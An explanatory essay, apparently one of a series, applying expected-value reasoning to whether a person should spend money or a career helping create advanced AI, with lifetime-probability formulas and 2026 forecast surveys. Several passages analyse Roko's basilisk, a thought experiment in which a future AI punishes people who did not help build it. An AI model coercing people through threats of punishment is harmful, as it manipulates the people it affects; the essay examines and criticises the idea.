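# The Chance That AI Is Created Within One Lifetime, and Whether It Is Rational to Help Create It

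## The choice, and the ideas needed to analyse it

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and forecasters disagree about whether it will arrive within a few years, within several decades or never. A given person may die before it arrives, so anyone thinking of giving money or years of work to help create it has to ask whether that help is worthwhile. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, has tools for analysing that question.

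A woman aged 40 expects to live to about 80. She can give a year's savings to an organisation that works on advanced AI, or she can leave her profession and join one. Either would be a contribution, which here means any costly act intended to help bring about advanced AI or make its arrival safer. Its cost (c) is what she gives up, such as a house deposit or the seniority she had built up in her old job. She bears this cost whether or not advanced AI ever arrives. What she gets in return depends on things she doesn't know, including whether anyone will succeed, when, and whether her help will have contributed.

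### Expected value

The usual way to compare acts with uncertain results is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. The sum is the act's expected value. Philosophers call it expected utility when they measure value by how strongly the chooser prefers one outcome to another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it, an outcome worth 5 to her whether or not it rains. If she leaves it at home, she gets wet if it rains, which is worth 0, and stays dry with her hands free if it doesn't, which is worth 10. Leaving it therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should take it.

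Suppose her order of preference stays the same but the distances between the outcomes change, so that carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2, and staying dry without it 8. Leaving it at home is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so she should leave it. The 40-year-old therefore can't settle her question just by knowing that she would rather have advanced AI than not. She also needs some idea of how strong that preference is compared with how much she values a year's savings.

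Value in this sense differs from money. The encyclopedia cites Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, in which a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper can't, because he would miss the 9,000 far more. Value also doesn't have to be selfish. Someone who prefers giving to charity over expensive dinners can maximise expected value as consistently as a selfish person can.

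The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Unbounded value and imprecise probabilities cause the most trouble for a bet on advanced AI, because some people think the whole human future is at stake and past cases don't give precise odds.

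### Probability as degree of belief

A person who puts the chance of advanced AI arriving in her lifetime at 30% is reporting a subjective probability, a measure of her own confidence. She can't calculate the chance from past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, because there are no past arrivals of advanced AI to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic way to attach a number to her confidence. Her probability for an event is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. At 30%, she regards 30 cents as a fair price for that bet.

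Real bets on advanced AI would measure this badly, because a dollar might buy far more, or nothing, in a world that AI had transformed. The encyclopedia mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. We can avoid this problem by asking what price she thinks is fair, whether or not she would ever place the bet.

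Her degrees of belief also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she gives 30% to the AI arriving before she is 60, 20% to it arriving between 60 and 80, and only 40% to it arriving before 80. Imagine a ticket for each prediction that pays a dollar if the prediction is correct. A bettor could sell her the first two tickets for 50 cents in total and buy the third from her for 40. If the AI arrives before she is 80, she collects a dollar on one ticket and pays out a dollar on another. If it doesn't, no more money changes hands. Either way, she loses 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the standard argument for obeying the rules of probability is that people who obey them never face one.

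This requirement is easy to meet. One person can meet it with a probability of 5% and another with 90%, and only evidence can decide between them. She may also have no single probability. If she would buy the ticket for 20 cents but sell it only for 40, her probability is imprecise, and she would do well to run any calculation at both ends of that range.

She first needs the creation probability (p), the chance that somebody creates advanced AI within a stated period, which for her is the forty years she expects to have left.

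### The world with the contribution and the world without it

The walker's umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but a contribution to advanced AI is supposed to affect whether advanced AI arrives. The benefit of donating therefore depends on how much the donation raises the probability of arrival. Suppose the donor puts that probability at 30%, values the AI's existence at 100 times a year's savings, and donates one year's savings. It would be a mistake to calculate her net gain as 0.3 × 100 − 1 = 29, because if she keeps her money, the AI still has very nearly a 30% chance of arriving, and she would enjoy it just the same.

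She needs to make a counterfactual comparison between the world in which she contributes and the world in which she doesn't, including what follows in each. *Just what is making a difference*, from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, defines making a difference as bringing about good things that would not have happened otherwise.

A method that the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to the statistician Leonard Savage makes the comparison exact. List the possible states of the world in such a way that her act doesn't influence which of them holds, then write down what each act leads to in each state. Let V be the shared benefit, the value to her of the AI's existence, which she receives whether or not she helped. (V can be negative, if the AI turns out badly.)

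| | AI arrives in her lifetime either way | AI arrives in her lifetime only if she helps | AI does not arrive in her lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| She helps | V − c | V − c | −c |
| She does not help | V | 0 | 0 |

If the AI will arrive whether or not she helps, or won't arrive in either case, she only loses c by helping. Helping gains her V only in the middle column, where her contribution is pivotal, meaning that the project succeeds only if she contributes. The expected gain from helping is therefore the probability of the middle column times V, minus c. That probability is the difference made, p1 − p0, where p1 is the probability that the AI is created if she contributes and p0 is the probability if she doesn't.

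If V is 100 times a year's savings, she breaks even only if her donation raises the probability of creation by one percentage point. If the donation raises it by one in a million, she spends a year's savings for an expected gain of 0.0001 times that amount.

The table has no column for the case in which the AI arrives only if she stays out of it, though such cases exist. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages the victim's spine because he lacks training. The paramedics would have managed a full recovery, so the bystander left the victim worse off even though he saved a life. A mediocre researcher can set a project back in the same way by taking a post that a better one would have filled, and the difference made is then negative.

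Changing career raises the question of replacement more sharply than giving money does. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has saved fewer than 100 extra lives if another surgeon would have taken the job. This is the textbook example, but 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns against relying on it, because a skilled job that one person turns down often stays empty when nobody else suitable can be found. Giving money raises a similar problem. If the 40-year-old would otherwise have given her savings to a hospital, the good the hospital would have done with them should be subtracted from the good they do elsewhere.

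If people like her tend to decide alike, her decision to give would be a sign that thousands of others are giving, and so that the AI is more likely to come. Under evidential decision theory, which uses the probability of an outcome given that she has acted, this is a reason to give. Under causal decision theory, only what her act brings about matters. The two theories agree whenever her choice is not evidence about which state of the world holds. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of the player's choice. The table above uses causal decision theory.

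### Three reasons to help

She might help because advanced AI would benefit everyone, for example through new medicines or cheaper goods. The strength of this reason depends on whose benefit she counts. If she cares about all people equally, V is a sum over billions of lives, and a tiny difference in the creation probability may be worth a year's savings, but it almost certainly isn't if she counts only her own share.

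In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, Roko (2010) attributed the difficulty to incentives, since markets pay people for serving strangers but charity doesn't. The altruist, he argued, gives a tiny benefit to each of billions of people, who don't notice it, while friends and family resent getting less of the altruist's money and time. Roko based the claim about resentment mostly on personal experience, and gave little weight to the studies of status and courtship he also cited. A commenter replied that people dislike losing a partner's attention to anything, altruistic or not. Even if that is right, altruists and the people close to them still give up money and time for a benefit spread thinly over strangers.

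She might also help because she wants to live to see it. If advanced AI led to cures for the diseases of old age, it could give her decades more life if it arrived when she was 79, but would do nothing for her personally if it arrived when she was 81, however much it helped others. When it arrives therefore matters to her as much as whether it does, and the same calculation would give quite different results for a woman of 70 or a student of 20. A person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, applies this reasoning to everyone now alive.

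Or she might expect the AI, or the people who own it, to treat helpers differently from everyone else, as companies do when they give shares to early staff. In the thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk, a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did nothing to help. The conditional reward (R) and the conditional punishment (D) depend on whether she helped, not on whether her help mattered. In the left-hand column of the table, where the AI arrives either way, she now gets R if she helps and D if she doesn't, so she can have a reason to help even if she is certain that her contribution makes no difference. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), a blog post that models a chooser moved only by reward and punishment, objects that such a person has to ignore the harm the AI would do to everyone else.

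### Three kinds of help

"Helping to bring about advanced AI" can mean making it more likely, making it arrive sooner or making it safer. A contribution to one of these aims may do nothing for the others, or may work against them.

Making AI more likely and making it arrive earlier are easy to confuse, because an earlier arrival also raises a person's chance of living to see it. Suppose that advanced AI is certain to arrive within the next eighty years, and that every year is equally probable. Someone with forty years left to live has a 40 in 80 chance of seeing it, or 50%. Bringing every possible date forward by one year would raise her chance to 41 in 80, about 51%, but the chance that people ever build the AI would stay at 100%. The earlier date would therefore be worth something to a person who wants AI in her own lifetime, and much less to a person who cares only that it exists eventually.

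Help that makes AI safer affects V instead of p. It raises the value of the AI or lowers the chance that V is negative, so it matters only if the AI is created. It is therefore most valuable when the AI is nearly certain to be created, which is when efforts to make that likelier are least valuable. A donor who is confident that others will build advanced AI anyway has little reason to fund them, but may have a strong reason to fund work that makes the AI less dangerous.

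Creating an AI sooner can also make it less safe, if the research needed to make it safe takes time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that researchers have done a great deal of work on estimating when such systems will arrive, but apparently much less on which arrival date would best reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent ruin.

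### Where the question has been argued

Much of the early argument took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Roko posted both his complaint about the altruist's burden and his basilisk there in 2010. Most LessWrong users rejected the basilisk, according to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*.

Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet, and philosophers have studied tiny probabilities of enormous gains for centuries since. Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* applies that reasoning to the decision whether to create AI. It weighs the catastrophe that AI might cause against the catastrophe that people might suffer without it.

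Economists have studied a similar problem in joint projects. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) models teams whose members can't observe one another's effort and don't know how long the project will take or whether it will succeed. The members free-ride, leaving effort to others while sharing in the result, and they also put off their own work.

The most direct recent treatment is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asks when to launch an AI far beyond human ability if only the interests of people now alive count. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he warned that it leaves out other important factors, which anyone choosing a date all things considered would have to take into account.

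## How likely AI is to arrive within one person's life

A 40-year-old deciding what to do with her savings needs to know the chance that advanced AI arrives while she is alive, which a forecast such as "an even chance of advanced AI by 2050" doesn't give her. To calculate it, she multiplies the chance that AI arrives in each future year by the chance that she is still alive then, and adds up the results. Suppose she gives a 3% chance to arrival in 2046, when she will be 60, and a 95% chance to reaching 60. That year adds 0.03 × 0.95, or 2.85 percentage points, to her total. The year 2096 adds almost nothing, however likely arrival is then, because she would have to live to 110.

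### A formula for one lifetime

The sum simplifies to a short formula if arrival and death both have constant hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per year that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Let q be feasibility, the chance that people can build the AI at all. Let λ be the hazard rate for the AI's arrival if they can, and μ the hazard rate for her death.

If the AI is feasible, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−λt), so the chance that it arrives in the brief moment dt after that is λe^(−λt)dt. The chance that she is alive at that moment is e^(−μt). Multiplying these together, adding up over all future moments and allowing for feasibility gives

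p = q ∫ λe^(−λt) e^(−μt) dt = qλ ∫ e^(−(λ+μ)t) dt = qλ / (λ + μ),

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. The fraction λ/(λ + μ) has a plain meaning. Her wait can end because the AI arrives or because she dies, and the fraction is the chance that the AI comes first.

Suppose, for example, that q = 0.8 and the median wait is 24 years. Then e^(−24λ) = ½, so λ = ln 2 / 24, or about 0.029. With a constant death rate μ, remaining life expectancy is 1/μ, so someone who expects to live 40 more years has μ = 1/40 = 0.025. Her chance of living to see the AI is 0.8 × 0.029 / (0.029 + 0.025), or about 43%. Someone who expects to live 10 more years has μ = 0.1 and a chance of about 18%.

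Real death rates are low at 40 and climb steeply later. A constant μ of 0.025 would kill half of all 40-year-olds within 28 years and leave about one in seven alive at 120. If she were certain to live exactly 40 more years, her chance would be 0.8 × (1 − e^(−40λ)), or 55%. For someone expected to live 10 more years, the same change raises the chance only from 18% to 20%. She could do the year-by-year sum with realistic figures from a life table, which lists the chance of surviving to each age.

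The formula also treats her death and the AI's arrival as independent, although a war that killed her might stop the research too. And it keeps q fixed, even though decades without success should make her less confident that anyone can build the AI.

### What forecasters said in 2026

The figures in the illustration match those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members first estimated the chance that, before 2100,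 more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does.

The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the middle year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a middle year of 2047.

A reader could easily take 2050 to be the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI, but half of 80% is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be around 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because the institute took the medians of the two questions separately.)

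The panel's dates also fit a constant arrival rate badly. With a median of 24 years, a constant rate would put the 25% point in 2036 and the 75% point in 2074, but the panel gave 2039 and 2065. The panel therefore expects the rate to rise over the coming decades. On its dates, someone who lives exactly 40 more years would have about a 60% chance of seeing AI arrive, and someone who lives exactly 10 more years about 15%.

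AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 answers. The respondents saw an even chance by 2042 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

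*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020, the median prediction on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was that the first "general AI system" would arrive in 2062. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a date of October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) focused on the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group projected how much AI speeds up programmers, how fast AI companies' revenue grows, and how long a programming task AI can complete. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His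 model had given 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. An automated coder would still fall short of advanced AI, since it might be poor at everything except programming.

In November the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have been. All of them now expected an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

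The evidence behind that change is thin for such a large conclusion. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down substantially, though they call for a pause or a slower pace. If the 40-year-old thinks a slowdown is as likely as not, their figures imply an 18% to 33% chance that no slowdown happens and such AI arrives before 2028. She would then add her estimate of the chance that a slowdown happens and it arrives by then anyway.

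### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The table below applies the formula to several of these forecasts, counting from 2026. The first row uses q = 0.8, and the others use q = 1 because their dates are not conditional on the AI ever arriving. The percentages are illustrative, since none of these groups forecasts a constant rate.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Year of an even chance | Chance with 40 expected years left | Chance with 10 expected years left |
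|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 at all | 43% | 18% |
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 63% | 30% |
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 | 28% | 9% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "general AI system" | 2032 | 82% | 54% |

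The two AI Impacts rows come from the same survey. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 56 years later and the 40-year-old's chance fell by more than half. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The definitions differ, but not in a way that could justify a 56-year gap. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts found the size of the gap hard to explain and thought the definitions and wording might account for part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

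The online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than a definition that requires outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation. Because definitions differ this much, the 40-year-old should decide which kind of AI would bring her the benefits she wants before she relies on anyone's predicted date. If she hopes for cures for the diseases of old age, a system that only writes software may do little for her.

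Even with a shared definition, experts disagree considerably. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose panel the institute surveyed again in 2026, attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to the uncertainty each expert expressed and about half to disagreement among experts answering the same questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%.

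The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who have been publishing less at the venues from which it drew its sample. This could make its dates too late if those researchers know more than others, or more accurate if enthusiasm for their own work leads them to expect AI too soon. The survey results aren't enough to determine which.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

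In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 17% chose twenty years, which proved wrong, and 25% chose more than fifty. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants answered a similar question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 7% expected this within 25 years, and 41% said it would never happen. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 3.9% thought that AGI could not be built. The questions and samples differ, but the view that human-level AI is impossible seems to have become much rarer, which is some reason to choose a high q.

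Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked by what year it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing if science continued without major disruption. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

Nobody can score those answers yet. A 10% forecast for 2022 isn't refuted if nothing arrives in 2022, and 2040 is still ahead. The averages also leave out some doubt, because Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers, which 16.5% of respondents gave for the 90% mark. Had they counted "never" as later than any date, the median for that mark would probably have been later than 2075. Only 4.1% answered "never" for the 50% mark, so its median of 2040 would hardly have changed.

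The expected date of human-level AI has moved earlier since 2016. AI Impacts survey respondents put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Sceptics often say that human-level AI is always 25 years away, and Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions tend to cluster at about that distance regardless of when they are made. If that pattern still held, the expected date would move a year later every year.

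Forecasts of AI progress over the past two years have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

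The institute's panel asked experts to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

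This evidence should pull her dates somewhat earlier, though 18 months is a short record, and errors made during one stretch of fast progress are not independent. Forecasts of progress on tests are also little guide to the last steps towards AI that does all intellectual work. Judgements can change quickly too, as the AI Futures group's did. In August it thought progress had run at 70% to 90% of the speed in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Three months later, after METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of that scenario. The acceleration they now inferred had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of their models in August.

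### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

The "Maes–Garreau law" is the claim that people who look forward to a technology predict it will arrive just before they die. The writer Kevin Kelly named it after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, and Joel Garreau, a journalist, who had each noticed the habit. If the claim is true, a predicted date depends partly on the predictor's age. A 30-year-old who hopes for AI would predict it in about fifty years, and a 70-year-old in ten.

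In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives. They compared 95 dated predictions with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such tendency. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Those results are consistent with each other. Most working adults can expect to live another 20 years, so a habit of saying "about 20 years" produces many dates within the predictors' own lifetimes, whatever they hope for. Habit and wishful thinking would lead to different predictions only among old predictors, because a wishful 75-year-old would have to predict a date less than 20 years away.

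The 2012–13 survey allows a rough check of the Maes–Garreau law. One of the survey's four groups came from the 100 most-cited authors in AI, whom Müller and Bostrom describe as senior and older than the average academic. Under the law, this group should have given early dates, but its median date for an even chance of AI was 2050, about 37 years away and beyond the likely lifespan of many in the group. Members of the Greek AI association also gave a median of 2050. The earliest median, 2040, came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a group Müller and Bostrom describe as committed to pursuing it.

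The comparison is weak evidence because it includes only 29 replies from the most-cited authors and 26 from the Greek association. It does suggest that enthusiasm for the project may matter more than age. People who think AGI is near have more reason to attend a conference about it, so the early dates could come from who chose to attend, even if no one's estimate was wishful.

### How wishful timing would bias the decision

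Evidence against a general law doesn't mean that no individual makes the error. Suppose the true median wait is 24 years, as in the illustration, but someone persuades herself that it is 15 because she badly wants to see advanced AI. If she has 40 expected years left, her estimated chance of living to see it rises from 43% to 52%. If she is older and has only 10, she needs AI to arrive sooner, and the same mistake raises her estimate from 18% to 25%, which is a larger increase in proportion.

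The benefit of her donation depends on the difference it makes, p1 − p0, so a higher p is not in itself a reason to help. Wishful timing is harmful if she forgets this and multiplies all of V by p. If she believes that AI will arrive soon whatever she does, she might even conclude that her savings are better spent elsewhere.

If she is motivated by a reward for helpers or a fear of punishment, overestimating p directly distorts her choice, because neither the reward nor the punishment depends on whether her help mattered. Mistakenly using 52% instead of 43% makes the expected reward or punishment about a fifth too large.

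Wishful thinking about when AI will arrive can also make the cost of helping to create it seem smaller. A woman who expects AI to make everyone rich by the time she is 55 may feel she gives up very little by emptying her retirement account. If AI still hasn't arrived when she is 80, she will need the money. She can guard against this by working out c for a world without advanced AI, and by checking whether she would still give if her chance of seeing it were 28% instead of 63%, the low and high ends of the range from AI Impacts' two questions.

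Adding years to every hopeful forecast would be a poor correction, because company leaders had strong motives to overpromise and were still closer to the truth than the superforecasters on Todd's scoring. She can write down her probabilities before she considers how much she wants to be there when AI arrives, and scrutinize a late date that would justify keeping her savings as closely as an early date that gives her hope.

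## How much one contribution changes the expected outcome

The 40-year-old can't decide whether to help from the creation probability alone. A high p can be a reason to give or to keep her money, depending on whether she hopes for a benefit everyone will share or a reward only helpers will get.

### The central formula

Economists studying revolutions met a similar problem. A new regime benefits everyone who suffered under the old one, including those who did not rebel. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) sets out a basic model with the same three cases as the AI donor's choice, in which one more rebel changes the result only if the two sides are closely matched. The expected gain from joining is therefore the same as before, (p1 − p0)V − c, where V is now the value of the new regime to the potential rebel.

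When thousands of people rebel, any one of them has close to zero chance of deciding the outcome. The model therefore predicts that nobody will rebel, yet people do. The economist Mancur Olson explained this with selective incentives, which are rewards only for people who take part and penalties only for people who don't. According to Econlib's summary, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that people join only if they expect large benefits tied to their own participation, such as a job in the new government.

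The conditional reward R and the conditional punishment D are selective incentives of this kind. (D is a positive number that counts as a loss.) If the 40-year-old helps, she pays c in any case, and with probability p1 the AI arrives and she receives V + R. Her expected value is

p1(V + R) − c.

If she doesn't help, she pays nothing, and with probability p0 the AI arrives and she receives V − D. Her expected value is

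p0(V − D).

Helping is the better choice when the first expression is larger than the second, which means

(p1 − p0)V + p1R + p0D > c.

This inequality extends the basic model of revolution, which has neither R nor D.

The first term is the shared benefit times the difference her help makes. The second is her expected reward, which she can collect only if the AI exists. The third is the punishment she expects to escape by helping, weighted by p0 because she would face punishment only if the AI were created without her. If the project can't succeed without her, p0 is zero and she has no punishment to fear, because there will be no AI to inflict it if she stays out. For an ordinary donor, p0 and p1 are so close that it hardly matters which multiplies R or D.

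The cost c should be net of any benefits she gets from helping that don't depend on the AI arriving. In *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, Apolte (2015) distinguishes between the rewards a new government hands out if the rebels win and the benefits rebels enjoy even if they lose, such as the feeling of having been part of a historic moment. A programmer who would enjoy working at an AI company more than her present job might have a c of zero or less, in which case she needs no further reason to move.

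Costs can also depend on the outcome. In Apolte's model, the regime can punish rebels only if it survives, so a better chance of victory also lowers the expected punishment for joining. Similarly, ten years in a failed field could leave the 40-year-old hard to employ. That part of her cost should be multiplied by 1 − p1, the chance that the AI doesn't arrive.

### When her help makes no difference to the outcome

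If her contribution leaves the creation probability unchanged, p1 and p0 are the same number p. The shared benefit drops out, and the inequality becomes

p(R + D) > c.

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* gives this rule but uses P instead of D for the punishment. Under the rule, if the probability of creation is 43%, she should help if the reward and the punishment together are worth more than about 2.3 times what she gives up. At 1%, they must be worth more than 100 times as much.

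The blog post derives this rule by leaving V out from the start. This is harmless if V is small, but V may be enormous for someone who cares about other people, and it can then matter even when p1 and p0 are almost equal.

Suppose p is 0.3, R + D is worth five times a year's savings, and helping costs one year's savings. Then p(R + D) is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so under the rule she should help. Now suppose that the AI would harm each of 8 billion people as much as losing half a year's savings would, and that she cares about all of them equally. V is then −4 billion. If her help raises the creation probability by only one in a billion, the first term of the full inequality is −4. The left side falls from 1.5 to −2.5, so she shouldn't help.

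The post also claims that belief in the AI is self-reinforcing, because the more people expect it, the more of them help and the more likely it becomes. This is compatible with a calculation in which one person's help leaves p unchanged, since a million people together can change p a great deal even if none of them changes it noticeably alone. Each of them could correctly judge that his own effect was negligible, follow the rule, and help build something that all of them would rather not exist.

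### Level and difference

In the full inequality, V is multiplied by a difference between two probabilities, while R and D are multiplied by the probabilities themselves. A high probability of creation therefore weakens the motive to help for the shared benefit but strengthens the motive to help for a reward. If p0 is 0.99, nobody's help can raise the probability by more than 0.01, so the shared benefit gives a person little reason to help. A reward for helpers keeps 99% of its value.

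A person who wants to live to see AI would see it whether or not she helped create it, just as she would receive the shared benefit either way. A recruiter who says that AI will certainly arrive within twenty years, and that people should join the effort so that they live to see it, has given them a reason to wait. The recruiter could still argue that their work would make AI arrive sooner or make it safer, or could offer them shares in the company.

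Safety work also depends on the level of p. If it raises the value of the AI by ΔV, her expected gain is pΔV.

### Why a low probability can mean two different things

How much she can raise p depends partly on why p has its current value. A 1% chance could mean that people could build the AI but hardly anyone is trying, or that many people are trying but the task is probably impossible.

A simple model separates the two. Suppose that, if the AI is feasible, each small unit of effort has the same chance of producing it, given that earlier effort hasn't. Let H be everyone's total effective effort during the period, measured so that a feasible AI still hasn't arrived by the end with probability e^(−H). Then

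p = q(1 − e^(−H)).

In the earlier example, where someone certain to live 40 more years had a 55% chance of seeing the AI, H is about 1.16.

Now let her add a small amount of effort ε. The probability rises by qe^(−H)(1 − e^(−ε)). For small ε, the last bracket is almost exactly ε. And since p = q − qe^(−H), the quantity qe^(−H) equals q − p. So

p1 − p0 ≈ (q − p)ε.

This follows from the assumed curve, and nobody has measured it for AI. The quantity q − p is the chance that people could build the AI but won't do so in time, the only case where more effort could change the result. The table compares three projects, with ε = 0.001 in the last column.

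| Project | q | p | H | Rise in p | Rise if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible but neglected | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.89ε | 0.089 percentage points |
| Probably impossible | 0.011 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.001ε | 0.0001 percentage points |
| Nearly settled | 0.9 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 0.01ε | 0.001 percentage points |

The neglected project and the probably impossible one both have a 1% chance of success, but the same added effort raises the neglected project's chance 890 times as much. A funder who knows only that a project has a 1% chance can't tell which kind it is.

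The table assumes that the donor's money buys the same ε in every row, but it may not. H could be 0.011 because a few people have barely started, or because a whole industry is working on a problem far too hard for it. When H is small, p is roughly qH, so a donor who supplies a given share of all the effort raises p by about the same share of its value. One of a hundred equal contributors would raise a 1% chance by about a hundredth of its value, or 0.01 percentage points, and a donor who supplies a millionth of the effort would raise it by about a millionth of its value.

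Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written on how to choose between research problems, similarly distinguishes problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, from those that may be possible but are too hard for anyone to solve soon, such as sending people to other stars. Extra work on either kind achieves very little at present.

Past failures don't show her which situation she is in. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a researcher who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. When an approach fails, the researcher can't be sure whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard. Decades without advanced AI leave the same doubt, because researchers may have tried the wrong methods on a problem of moderate difficulty.

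### What a year's savings might buy

To estimate her influence, she needs some idea of how hard the problem is, which she may not know even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of total resources as equally likely to bring success, within the plausible range of difficulty. If people have already spent z dollars without success, and the problem could plausibly require at most y, one more dollar has a chance of about 1/(z ln(y/z)) of solving it.

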